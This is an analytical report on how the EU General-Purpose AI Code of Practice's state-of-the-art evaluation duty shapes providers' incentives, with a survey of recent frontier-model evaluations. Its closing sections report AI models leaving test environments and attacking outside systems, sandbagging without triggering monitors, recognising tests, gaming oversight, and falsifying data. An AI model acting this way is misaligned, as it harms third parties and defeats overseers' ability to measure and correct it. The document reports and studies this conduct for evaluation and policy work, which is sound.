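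The chemical company DuPont relied on its lead in research. According to Puller, it invested more than $400 million in substitutes for CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer. It supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, while many smaller producers had no substitutes ready. Some analysts believe that DuPont wanted to recover a market in which cheaper competitors had been gaining ground. Whirlpool designed more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. These cases show that companies with better technology sometimes welcome tougher regulation, but not that the prospect of regulation caused their research. Puller claims only that this prospect may have increased innovation.

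Puller also warns that his figures depend on the equations he chose and are hard to match to a specific industry. His model fits AI imperfectly because it assumes that innovation makes a given standard cheaper to meet, as an automated test might if it replaced weeks of work by experts. The laboratory study reveals more than exam questions but costs more. Its inventor therefore saves nothing on compliance to offset the ratchet, and has to rely on rivals finding the study even more burdensome.

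Anthropic describes its own strategy as a "race to the top", in which it hopes to set an example in safety that other companies feel pressure to follow. Like the strategy of raising rivals' costs, this gives a company a reason to adopt a better method first. But easy copying helps a race to the top, because it spreads the practice through the industry, whereas it defeats the purpose of raising rivals' costs. A company that publishes its protocols and code and helps others use them is therefore acting more like a leader in a race to the top, although it may still benefit from the reputation this brings.

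### Leading with a modest standard

A company can also take the lead to keep the requirement low. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, modelled two firms that sell products of different quality while a government prepares a minimum standard. In their model, if the higher-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the government sets the standard, the government chooses a weaker standard than it otherwise would, and society is worse off.

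*Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), an earlier version of the study, helps explain why the better firm would want this. When the government sets a minimum standard, both firms improve their products, but the difference in quality shrinks, so they compete harder on price and the industry's profits fall. Customers gain more than the firms lose. The better firm prefers a weaker standard because it keeps the competitor's product visibly inferior.

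The order of events probably explains the government's response. If the standard comes first, the weaker firm has to raise its quality, and the better firm improves as well to stay ahead. Once the better firm has set its quality, the standard can improve only the weaker firm's product, so a demanding standard achieves less.

In AI, a provider might publish a respectable but inexpensive set of biological tests and commit to using them on every model. The AI Office, short of staff and needing a workable standard, might accept these tests as the reference, though it would otherwise have pressed for laboratory studies. The requirement could then end up lower than if nobody had moved early, even though the provider would deserve some credit for going first and its competitors might have to improve.

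The Code limits this tactic, because a provider's early commitment to a test does not make that test sufficient once a university publishes a better one. The parallel with the model is also loose, since customers can compare refrigerators more easily than risk assessments, and a provider may not want to keep its rivals' tests visibly worse. But Lutz and colleagues also warn that long delays between a law's adoption and its implementation give firms time to commit first, and that warning does apply. The AI Act left providers about two years between its adoption and the start of enforcement.

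### When publishing pays

A simple formula can show when a provider would gain by publishing a new method. It is only an illustration and does not come from Puller or the other economists. Publishing pays when

(p − q)(φR − C) + b > 0.

Here p is the probability that the method becomes a requirement if the provider publishes it, and q is the probability that it becomes one if the provider does not. The requirement would cost the provider C and its rivals R each year, and the provider would gain a fraction φ of R as a commercial advantage. The term b covers the other yearly gains from publishing, such as the AI Office's trust, a better reputation and a smaller safety margin.

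Suppose that p is 0.8, q is 0.5, C is €2 million, φ is 0.3 and b is €0.1 million. If the requirement costs the rivals €3 million, the provider's advantage is worth €0.9 million, which is €1.1 million less than its own cost. Publishing raises the probability of the requirement by 0.3, so the expected loss is €0.33 million. The other gains reduce this to €0.23 million, so the provider does better to withhold the method. If the requirement costs the rivals €8 million, the advantage is worth €2.4 million, and publishing brings an expected gain of €0.22 million. The provider breaks even when the requirement costs its rivals about €5.6 million.

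C depends on whether the provider would run the study anyway. If it would run the study every year for its own purposes, a requirement to do so adds nothing to its costs, and C is close to zero. Publishing is then worthwhile in both examples. This may be the most common reason to lead, since a company that already uses a method loses little when it is required to use it. If the provider would otherwise run the study only once, on its flagship model, a requirement to repeat it would add to its costs, and C would be higher.

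Outside researchers can change the answer. If they would almost certainly publish the same method anyway, p − q is close to zero. Take the case in which rivals pay €3 million, and let q rise from 0.5 to 0.79:

| Rivals' cost (R) | p − q | Expected result of publishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3 million | 0.30 | −€0.23 million | Withhold |
| €8 million | 0.30 | +€0.22 million | Publish |
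| €3 million | 0.01 | +€0.09 million | Publish |

In the last row, the provider gains almost nothing by hiding the method and may as well take the credit for it. Active outside research therefore weakens the motive to stall, but it also weakens the motive to raise rivals' costs, because rivals would face the requirement anyway. The decision then depends on b. If security or commercial secrecy makes b negative, the provider may stay silent even though its silence hardly affects what the AI Office will require.

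## Whether one provider's advance raises what is required of all

The motives to stall and to lead both depend on the assumption that the AI Office will come to expect a better method once one exists. Otherwise, the provider that invented the €3 million laboratory study could run it once and stop, and its rivals would not have to spend anything if it published the method. The Code's text supports this assumption, but more strongly for some methods and models than for others.

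### One study, clause by clause

Suppose the inventor's flagship model went on sale in January, after a risk assessment that relied on exam-style questions about pathogens. In April the laboratory study shows that novices get much further with the model's help than the exam scores suggested.

Measure 7.6 applies first. Under the European Commission's text, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. Examples include developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". Measure 1.2 requires a full risk assessment with the update. The provider may keep any earlier parts that are still appropriate, but its evaluations must again be at least state-of-the-art. So the inventor has to reassess a model it is already selling, using the laboratory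 study or something as good.

The clause gives a provider a reasonable time, with no fixed deadline, to make an update after it becomes aware of the grounds for one. The inventor's time starts in April. If it publishes the study in September, its competitors' time starts then, because that is when they learn that exam questions like theirs miss real dangers. The Code obliges each signatory to revise its own assessment without any action by the AI Office, whereas in Puller's economic model the regulator revises the standard.

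It is less clear whether a better method always requires other providers to update their reports. It does on a broad reading, but on a narrow one it does so only if it casts doubt on the conclusion about a particular model. If a competitor's model fails even elementary biology questions, a better test is unlikely to change anyone's view of it, so the competitor would not need to update its report. The narrow reading seems to fit the text better, since the clause gives better methods only as an example of why a provider might doubt its earlier case. That reading also weakens the ratchet, which would then bind mainly providers whose models are close to a danger tier.

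Measure 7.6 mentions evaluation methods but not methods of risk modelling or risk estimation, so a better way to estimate how many people would attempt an attack would require an update only if it suggested that the existing assessment was materially wrong. Otherwise it would apply from the next full assessment, which is seldom far off. Providers must complete one before releasing each new model, and they must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies.

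Measure 1.3 requires the provider's Framework to stay at least state-of-the-art, with a review at least every twelve months. The Code lists incidents, changed risks and changes in how the provider develops its models as examples of reasons for an earlier review. The laboratory study would probably change little in the Framework, which describes the provider's methods only at a high level. A better way of setting risk tiers would affect it more than a better biology test would.

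A new method makes it harder for competitors to justify their choices under Measure 10.1. A competitor can answer that nothing better is available until the laboratory study exists, but then it has to explain why its own test is as good or why the risk does not call for more. These explanations may vary in quality, though. Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) that the Code leaves providers discretion over what counts as an adequate justification.

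The advance may also affect companies that have not signed the Code. According to the law firm Bristows, the Commission expects non-signatories to report their compliance measures, and its guidelines refer to a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's. A non-signatory such as Meta would then have to explain any test less thorough than the Code requires. Article 56 of the EU AI Act also allows the Commission to formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU.

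### Exemptions for models that are no riskier

In the earlier example, the provider avoided the study because it feared having to repeat it on ten smaller models. The Code makes this less likely. Recital (a) makes an exception for less advanced methods that conclusively rule out a risk. Under recital (c), scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and providers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

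The Code also has a category for "similarly safe or safer" models. The provider compares a new model with a reference model, usually one that has already passed a full assessment. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different risk scenario, scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, and has no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. The benchmarks must be at least state-of-the-art.

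For such a model, the provider can skip independent external testing, free access for outside evaluators after release, the six-monthly report updates and the public summary. The Code does not expressly remove the duty to run state-of-the-art evaluations internally, but a provider could reasonably argue from recitals (a) and (c) that a model no more capable than the flagship does not need its own €3 million study.

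If the AI Office accepts this argument, the provider has less to lose by running the study. With all ten smaller models subject to the requirement, it expected to lose €10 million on them and gain €1 million on the flagship. If nine are exempt, the expected loss falls to €1 million and the provider breaks even. If all ten are exempt, the provider should run the study. The exemptions therefore weaken the ratchet most for a company that releases one powerful model and many lesser versions of it, and much less for one whose releases are each more capable than the last.

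A provider can also lose an exemption if a better test reveals a serious danger in the reference model, because that model may no longer serve as a reference. The provider then has six months to find another reference or complete the duties it skipped for every model that depended on the comparison. A single advance could therefore bring back duties for a whole family of models. The Code is more lenient towards older models. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having passed the Code's assessment, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

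### Cheaper tests and more revealing tests

Proportionality, a principle of EU law, also limits what the AI Office can demand for a frontier model. Any test the Office requires must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* how the principle could apply to AI testing. Campos is a co-author, and several of the team work at the AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

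A suitable test gives meaningful information about the risk. It should resemble real conditions, relate to the specific danger, follow sound measurement practice and detect changes in a model's performance. A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, is poor at detecting such changes.

A test is necessary if no other test is at least as effective and less burdensome. If E stands for effectiveness and B for burden, test x is necessary unless there is a test y for which

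E(y) ≥ E(x) and B(y) < B(x).

Burden includes money, staff, computing power and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. The last requirement, balance, is that the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit.

Some invented figures show how this treats different kinds of innovation. Suppose providers can choose among three established pathogen tests, and someone then invents two more:

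| Test | Cost per model | Dangerous abilities it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | €50,000 | 40% |
| Biologists grade the model's written plans | €400,000 | 60% |
| Laboratory study | €3 million | 85% |
| New: simulated laboratory | €1 million | 85% |
| New: extended laboratory study | €6 million | 90% |

The simulated laboratory detects as many dangerous abilities as the real one at a third of the cost, so the €3 million study is no longer necessary and the AI Office should stop insisting on it. The extended study adds an option without making any other test unnecessary. The AI Office can require it only if detecting another 5% of dangerous abilities justifies spending another €5 million. A cheaper test of equal quality therefore lowers the most that the AI Office can make providers spend for a given level of effectiveness, while a better but more expensive test raises the requirement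 only if the added benefit justifies the added cost.

In practice, nobody can reduce effectiveness to a single percentage. Mougan and colleagues stress that one test may reveal more about some aspects of a risk and less about others, and that somebody has to judge whether the remaining differences matter. A provider that prefers the cheaper test will naturally argue that these differences do not matter.

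Three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software illustrate the problem. HonestCyberEval shows the model the code segments in which researchers have planted flaws, so failure is informative but success shows little. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, but it requires several connected systems. CyberGym covers more vulnerabilities and gives stronger statistical evidence, but it appears to cost the most. None of the three makes the others unnecessary, because each achieves some level of effectiveness at a lower cost than the others could.

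A regulator might therefore begin with HonestCyberEval and move to harder tests only if the model did well or other signs of danger appeared. Not every provider would then have to run CyberGym just because it exists. Providers of the most capable models would still usually face the harder tests, since their models are the most likely to do well on the easy one. Mougan and colleagues would also weigh the burden against the provider's size and how much it caused its own difficulties, so a large company that left itself two weeks for testing could hardly use lack of time as an excuse.

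The Code also gives providers a better reason to cut the cost of assessment than to make it more revealing. Recital (f) encourages wider adoption of equally safe but more efficient methods and counts them as advances in the state of the art. It also encourages innovation generally, including safeguards that preserve a model's useful abilities but take more technical effort. It offers no comparable credit for a test that finds more danger and costs more. Such a test can still become state of the art under the Code's definition, but its inventor then pays more for assessment. The inventor of the simulated laboratory, by contrast, saves €2 million each time it would otherwise have used a real one, even if the AI Office never recognises the achievement.

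This preference has two limits. First, a cheaper test can widen the duty. Suppose the AI Office considers a €3 million study proportionate only for the flagship. If an invention cuts the price to €300,000, officials may want the study on the ten smaller models too, which would raise the total bill to €3.3 million. Second, cheaper tests have to be validated against expensive ones. To show that a simulated laboratory is as good as a real one, somebody has to compare their results. If every provider waits for the cheaper method, nobody will have the evidence needed to validate it.

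### Who can hold the standard down

Best practice depends on what providers accept. If they all rejected the laboratory study, it would not be best practice, however good it was. Rejecting it could keep expectations low for scenarios, risk tiers and safety margins, because the Code requires only that these be "appropriate". It would not lower the standard for evaluations, which must meet the state of the art, a higher standard than best practice.

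That definition makes more sense if the best available method satisfies the duty however many companies use it. Taken literally, it would make the laboratory study best practice once every provider had adopted it, and the state of the art would then have to be something better, even if nothing better existed.

The Code does not name anyone to judge whether a method is better. In the policy memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) argue that the wider community of experts, including academics and civil society, should decide. The Future Society (2026), a think tank that helped write the memo, writes in its summary that anyone with robust evidence can advance the state of the art. On this view, a university could raise the standard even if every provider objected. The evidence could come from peer review, independent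 reproduction or a structured survey of experts.

Providers still control much of what a university would need. A new method for detecting hidden abilities is hard to validate without access to a frontier model, preferably one without its usual safeguards. Measure 3.5 reduces this control by requiring a signatory that has released a model to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it may delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases. But the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, and the Code does not define an adequate number.

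A provider can also resist a new method by saying that it costs too much. Only the companies know exactly what it would take to fit a test into their own systems, so outsiders will struggle to check such claims. The claims become much easier to challenge once a competitor has run the test and reported its costs. This may be the most practical way one provider's advance affects the others.

The AI Office can also hold the standard down by not saying what it considers state of the art. Providers can then argue in good faith that the experts have not settled the matter. Eder and colleagues propose that the AI Office monitor gaps in current methods, invite evidence from anyone, assess it with help from the Scientific Panel of independent experts and announce the result. The Future Society also proposes a register of current state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details.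 In July 2025, the Code's chairs asked for a review about every two years and for continuing guidance in between on how to comply as the field develops.

A register would strengthen both motives, because a provider could foresee that its method was likely to become a requirement and roughly when. It would also make stalling harder to hide. An entry based on a university's work would take effect even if no company had cooperated.

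### When only the inventor knows the method

Even if the inventor does not share the laboratory study with other providers, it must disclose it to the AI Office, because Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. The report must explain how the testers ran and scored each evaluation and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Under recital (d), the AI Office must treat this information according to Article 78 of the Act, which protects confidential information, so the Office cannot simply give the protocol to a competitor.

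Although the definition of the state of the art does not require a method to be public, the AI Office would have a weak case against a competitor for not using a method it could not have known about. A fine requires at least negligence. Article 55 of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, also refers to "standardised protocols and tools", a phrase that hardly fits a procedure known to only one company. Under the criteria that Eder and colleagues propose, a method must be technically feasible for providers to adopt and open to independent scrutiny. Partial disclosure may be enough where full publication would create a security risk, but complete secrecy would not meet these criteria.

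The AI Office could still learn from the secret study. Without revealing the protocol, it could ask a competitor whether that company had ever tested its model with novices in a laboratory. It could also tell all providers that it expects some evidence from human participants. This would raise expectations but leave each company to work out its own method.

Unlike other providers, the inventor knows the method, has shown that it can use it and already has the results. Even if the study does not count as state of the art until outsiders have examined it, a worrying result may show that the earlier risk assessment was wrong, which is enough to require an update under Measure 7.6. The inventor also cannot easily dismiss its own study as too unreliable to use, because the Code accepts secure release of the data and code to the AI Office as one way of showing that others could reproduce a result.

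A secret method therefore probably binds its inventor and hardly anyone else. The provider has to meet a higher standard from then on, but its rivals' compliance costs don't rise, so it gains no competitive advantage. A provider that foresees this has a strong reason not to develop the method, but one that has already developed it has a reason to publish. Publishing can also help a company show that its evaluation team is qualified, since a published method that has passed peer review or come into wide use counts in favour of the staff who designed it.

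### What lawyers and officials have settled

Legal scholars have mostly identified these questions rather than answered them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (April 2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions have more than one reasonable interpretation. Eder and colleagues found that neither the Act nor the Code specifies how to identify the state of the art, how to settle competing claims about it or when to update what regulators expect.

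The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the Code in detail, but on a different question: who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule, along with proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle of reading a rule so that it has practical effect.

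These interpretive methods support different readings of the state-of-the-art duty. The word "forefront" and the Code's aim of keeping up with AI development support a strong ratchet. *Effet utile* counts against any reading that would let providers fix the standard by staying silent. Proportionality limits how much each new assessment method can add to the duty. Mougan and colleagues explain that EU regulators have some discretion where a decision depends on a complex assessment of evidence, so judges might not settle the technical question themselves if a provider took a dispute to court.

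Some disagreements about methods are not purely technical either. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. When the model refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This may exaggerate the model's abilities. A company that counts refusals as failures risks underestimating them, which is a more dangerous error, but it is not necessarily behind on the science. Martino Lena wants the next version of the Code to make providers disclose such choices in a common format so that the AI Office can compare them.

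### The first requests and what followed

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August 2026 as very cooperative. The Office's first formal letters were titled "Simple request for information". Reports give two dates for the letters, and Wright (2026) supports the earlier, 24 August, in *AI Round-Up*, a law firm's monthly review. The later date fell on the weekend when Commissioner Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn, which may explain the difference.

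The Commission confirmed on 1 September that the requests went to more than thirty companies, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Mondaq describes two sets of requests and applies that figure to the set on copyright and training data, so the figure does not show that the AI Office questioned thirty companies about systemic risk. The copyright set went to companies that had not published summaries of their data or taken part in informal talks. The other set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and the Commission has not published a list of its recipients.

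Boursorama describes these requests as a procedure that precedes any formal investigation. Each must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can itself evaluate a model under Article 92.

Recent security incidents appear to have influenced the timing of the EU's requests more than progress in testing methods did. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked AI developers to detail their safety practices a few weeks after a series of such incidents at leading AI companies. In July, an agent running on OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

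*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later went back to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission asked the companies what practices they had changed after accidents. Of the reported questions, this one comes closest to letting one company's advance raise what is required of the others, which both motives depend on. If OpenAI's answer described a better test for whether a model will break out of its environment, officials would have a reason to ask Anthropic why it did not use something similar. But nothing in the reported questions indicates that the Commission compared the companies' methods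 with the best available.

Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society, two other organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers urge the EU to follow the information requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Without such checks, a provider could call an ordinary test state-of-the-art with little risk of being contradicted.

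By early December 2026, there was no public report of the AI Office telling any provider that its methods fell below the state of the art. It may have done so privately, since both the compliance talks and the Model Reports are largely confidential. Campos predicted that a good new method could become an official request within 8 to 12 months. Almost seventeen months after the Code appeared, there was no public example of this. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because the AI Office could not enforce the rules for most of that time.

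## How providers' evaluations and risk models have changed since July 2025

The AI Office has published no list of state-of-the-art methods, but outsiders can see much of what has changed by comparing the system cards that developers published shortly before the Code with recent ones.

OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, after testing whether it could help with biological and chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. It concluded that o3 fell below its "High" danger level in all three areas, but warned that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. Most of its biology tests were written questions. In May, Anthropic reported a more ambitious test of Claude Opus 4, in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model scored about two and a half times as high as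 those with only the internet. Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning mark for cyberattacks but not the danger threshold.

xAI started from a lower base. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, although it had promised in its Framework to share evaluation results, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A draft of that Framework had also contained specific danger thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August. Grok 4's results on cyber tests were above the thresholds in the draft.

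### What providers had promised

Stelling and colleagues rated the Frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, which Campos founded. They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table gives five companies' overall scores and their scores on the two parts of the rating closest to risk assessment.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
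|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion. For governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, the ceiling is 75%, so companies could improve a great deal by imitating one another. For risk analysis it is only 39%, so going higher would require someone to invent better methods, or at least adopt them from other industries.

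These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They are also weak evidence of change since the Code, because the Anthropic policy that the researchers rated dates from May 2025. The raters have their own interests too. They took their criteria from a risk management framework that Campos and others had proposed, and SaferAI helped write the Framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

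### What general benchmarks miss

A provider cannot meet the Code's evaluation requirements with general benchmarks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, most of which are widely used, by the model abilities and tendencies that the Code lists. The researchers first compared the language model's judgements with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. Agreement was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

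Only 31 of the questions tested offensive cyber skills, and 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested a model's tendency to make things up.

The gaps partly reflect which benchmarks the researchers chose. All six were general tests, such as collections of exam questions, and did not include the specialised biology tests from SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic already used. The zeros are therefore evidence about general benchmarks, but much weaker evidence about what the leading providers were testing. The 88.2% of questions that Prandi and colleagues report as covering harmful manipulation is also weaker coverage than it looks, because they counted factual errors and social bias as components of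 manipulation. Only 642 questions, about 0.3%, tested persuasion or deception directly.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The biggest advance in biological testing came from outside the companies, though with their help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. For eight weeks, participants spent four hours each working day in a Massachusetts laboratory, trying to teach themselves five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the steps separate.

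The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Chance alone could easily produce a difference this small.

But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

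Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI hinders people, to 2.62. They added this analysis because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

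Active Site, a research organisation, ran the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, funded it together with two philanthropies, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon helped design and run it. The funders gave advice but had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main question in advance and assessed the results without knowing who had used AI. These precautions make it hard for a funder to bias the result. However, two funders each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

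The trial's results were some good news for providers, because the models helped novices less in the laboratory than the models' scores on written tests might suggest. The trial's figure of 1.42 is not directly comparable with the two-and-a-half-fold effect that Anthropic found, since Anthropic scored written plans. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case, because the models date from mid-2025 and novices may get more out of AI as they become used to it. The trial began two weeks before the Code appeared, so its design cannot have been a response to the final text.

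### Testing what a model does unprompted

Other new tests examine whether a model will cause harm when nobody has asked it to. Several of those in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follow from the attack on Hugging Face. In one, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and planted a system that the model could break into for the answer but had no permission to attack. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra did so in none.

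The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got a worse result from a similar test. It put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went after outside targets in 2 of 500. Across these tests, its methods included trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. A provider that had run only the test with the planted shortcut might have thought the problem was solved. OpenAI cautions that its result of zero covers only two planted systems in one kind of task.

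OpenAI has also tried to make its tests resemble ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its coding agent, replayed each up to the last step, and let the new model, Astra, continue. Another AI model simulated the responses of files and programs, and a monitor rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for its predecessor.

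Neither model received a flag at level 4, which means misconduct that is part of a broader plan. As a statistical rule of thumb, if something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, which here is about 1 in 18,000. This limit is useful for employees' coding tasks, assuming the monitor misses nothing, but outside users may ask for very different things.

### Tests that the models have outgrown

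Tests also lose their value as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or other material the model reads, because recent models score too close to the maximum. The problem is more serious for METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI models can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR placed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks cannot measure reliably beyond that length.

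METR's tasks, one of the best-known tests of autonomy, can no longer detect small improvements in the strongest models. A provider that runs them may learn only that its model's abilities exceed what they can measure. Mougan and colleagues consider a test more informative if it can detect such improvements, so a provider that keeps its tests unchanged can end up with worse evidence than it had a year earlier.

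### Elicitation

Elicitation has changed less visibly among the leaders, partly because they were already fairly good at it. Before the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic tested versions of their models that they had trained not to refuse dangerous requests, and gave those versions tools. In the SaferAI rating, OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how it brings out a model's full abilities, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 75%, and five companies scored zero. The Code's minimum is to match the skills of a realistic attacker, which may require little new from OpenAI but a great deal from some of the others.

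The biology trial shows why a realistic attacker is hard to define. Each participant received four hours of training in using AI. Afterwards, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of their cells might have helped the model advise them. Yet people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at growing cells. The trial measured what beginners achieved with the models after this training. A determined attacker could spend months learning to ask better questions, so testers who want a safety margin also need to know what a skilled user could achieve.

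Giving attackers more attempts is another way to test harder. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, used 1,810 prompt-injection attacks on Astra and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the previous model. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

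1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the attempts were independent, an overall rate of 8.5% in 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, so a provider that reported only the single-attempt rate could make the same model look about fourteen times as safe.

Astra also presents a problem that more effort alone may not solve. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform, it could do so without alerting the monitors designed to detect this. OpenAI has seen this mainly when it told the model to evade monitoring, and the model may never do it otherwise. But every method of elicitation relies on testers recognising when a poor result understates the model's real ability, and they can now be less sure of doing so.

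### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Testers look for signs that a model has recognised a test in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, found higher rates in its own scenarios, with 41.1% when the model reasoned at length and 50.6% at the highest setting.

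To see how much this could matter, suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at a rate r whenever it does not. If it recognises a share a of the tests, the testers will observe a rate of

(1 − a) × r.

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time in use, but never in tests it recognises. If it recognises half the tests, its provider would measure a rate of 1%. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the provider would measure 0.2%, and might think the model had become five times as safe when its behaviour in use had not changed.

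OpenAI now measures this problem in several ways. It repeated its comparison using only the cases in which neither model had mentioned a test, and Astra still received about 57% fewer flags at level 3. It also showed another AI model pairs of real and replayed tasks and asked it to pick the real one. That model mistook Astra's replay for the real task 42.6% of the time; a rate of 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. OpenAI also tracks what it calls *oversight gaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it and acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test.

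Most of these checks rely on what the model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Astra can also do much more without writing out any reasoning. The number of flags could therefore have fallen partly because misconduct has become harder to see. OpenAI acknowledges that it may soon have much less confidence in its monitoring if the trend continues, and is looking into alternatives such as reading a model's internal activity.

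The outside testers drew cautious conclusions. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor. Apollo nevertheless considered Astra's low rates of misconduct weak evidence about its alignment, because Astra recognised many of the tests and Apollo had little time. AISI noticed that Astra often considered in its reasoning that the hacking exercise might be a simulation, which might explain some of the attacks. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted, so a model that misbehaves only when it believes a situation is fake could still be dangerous.

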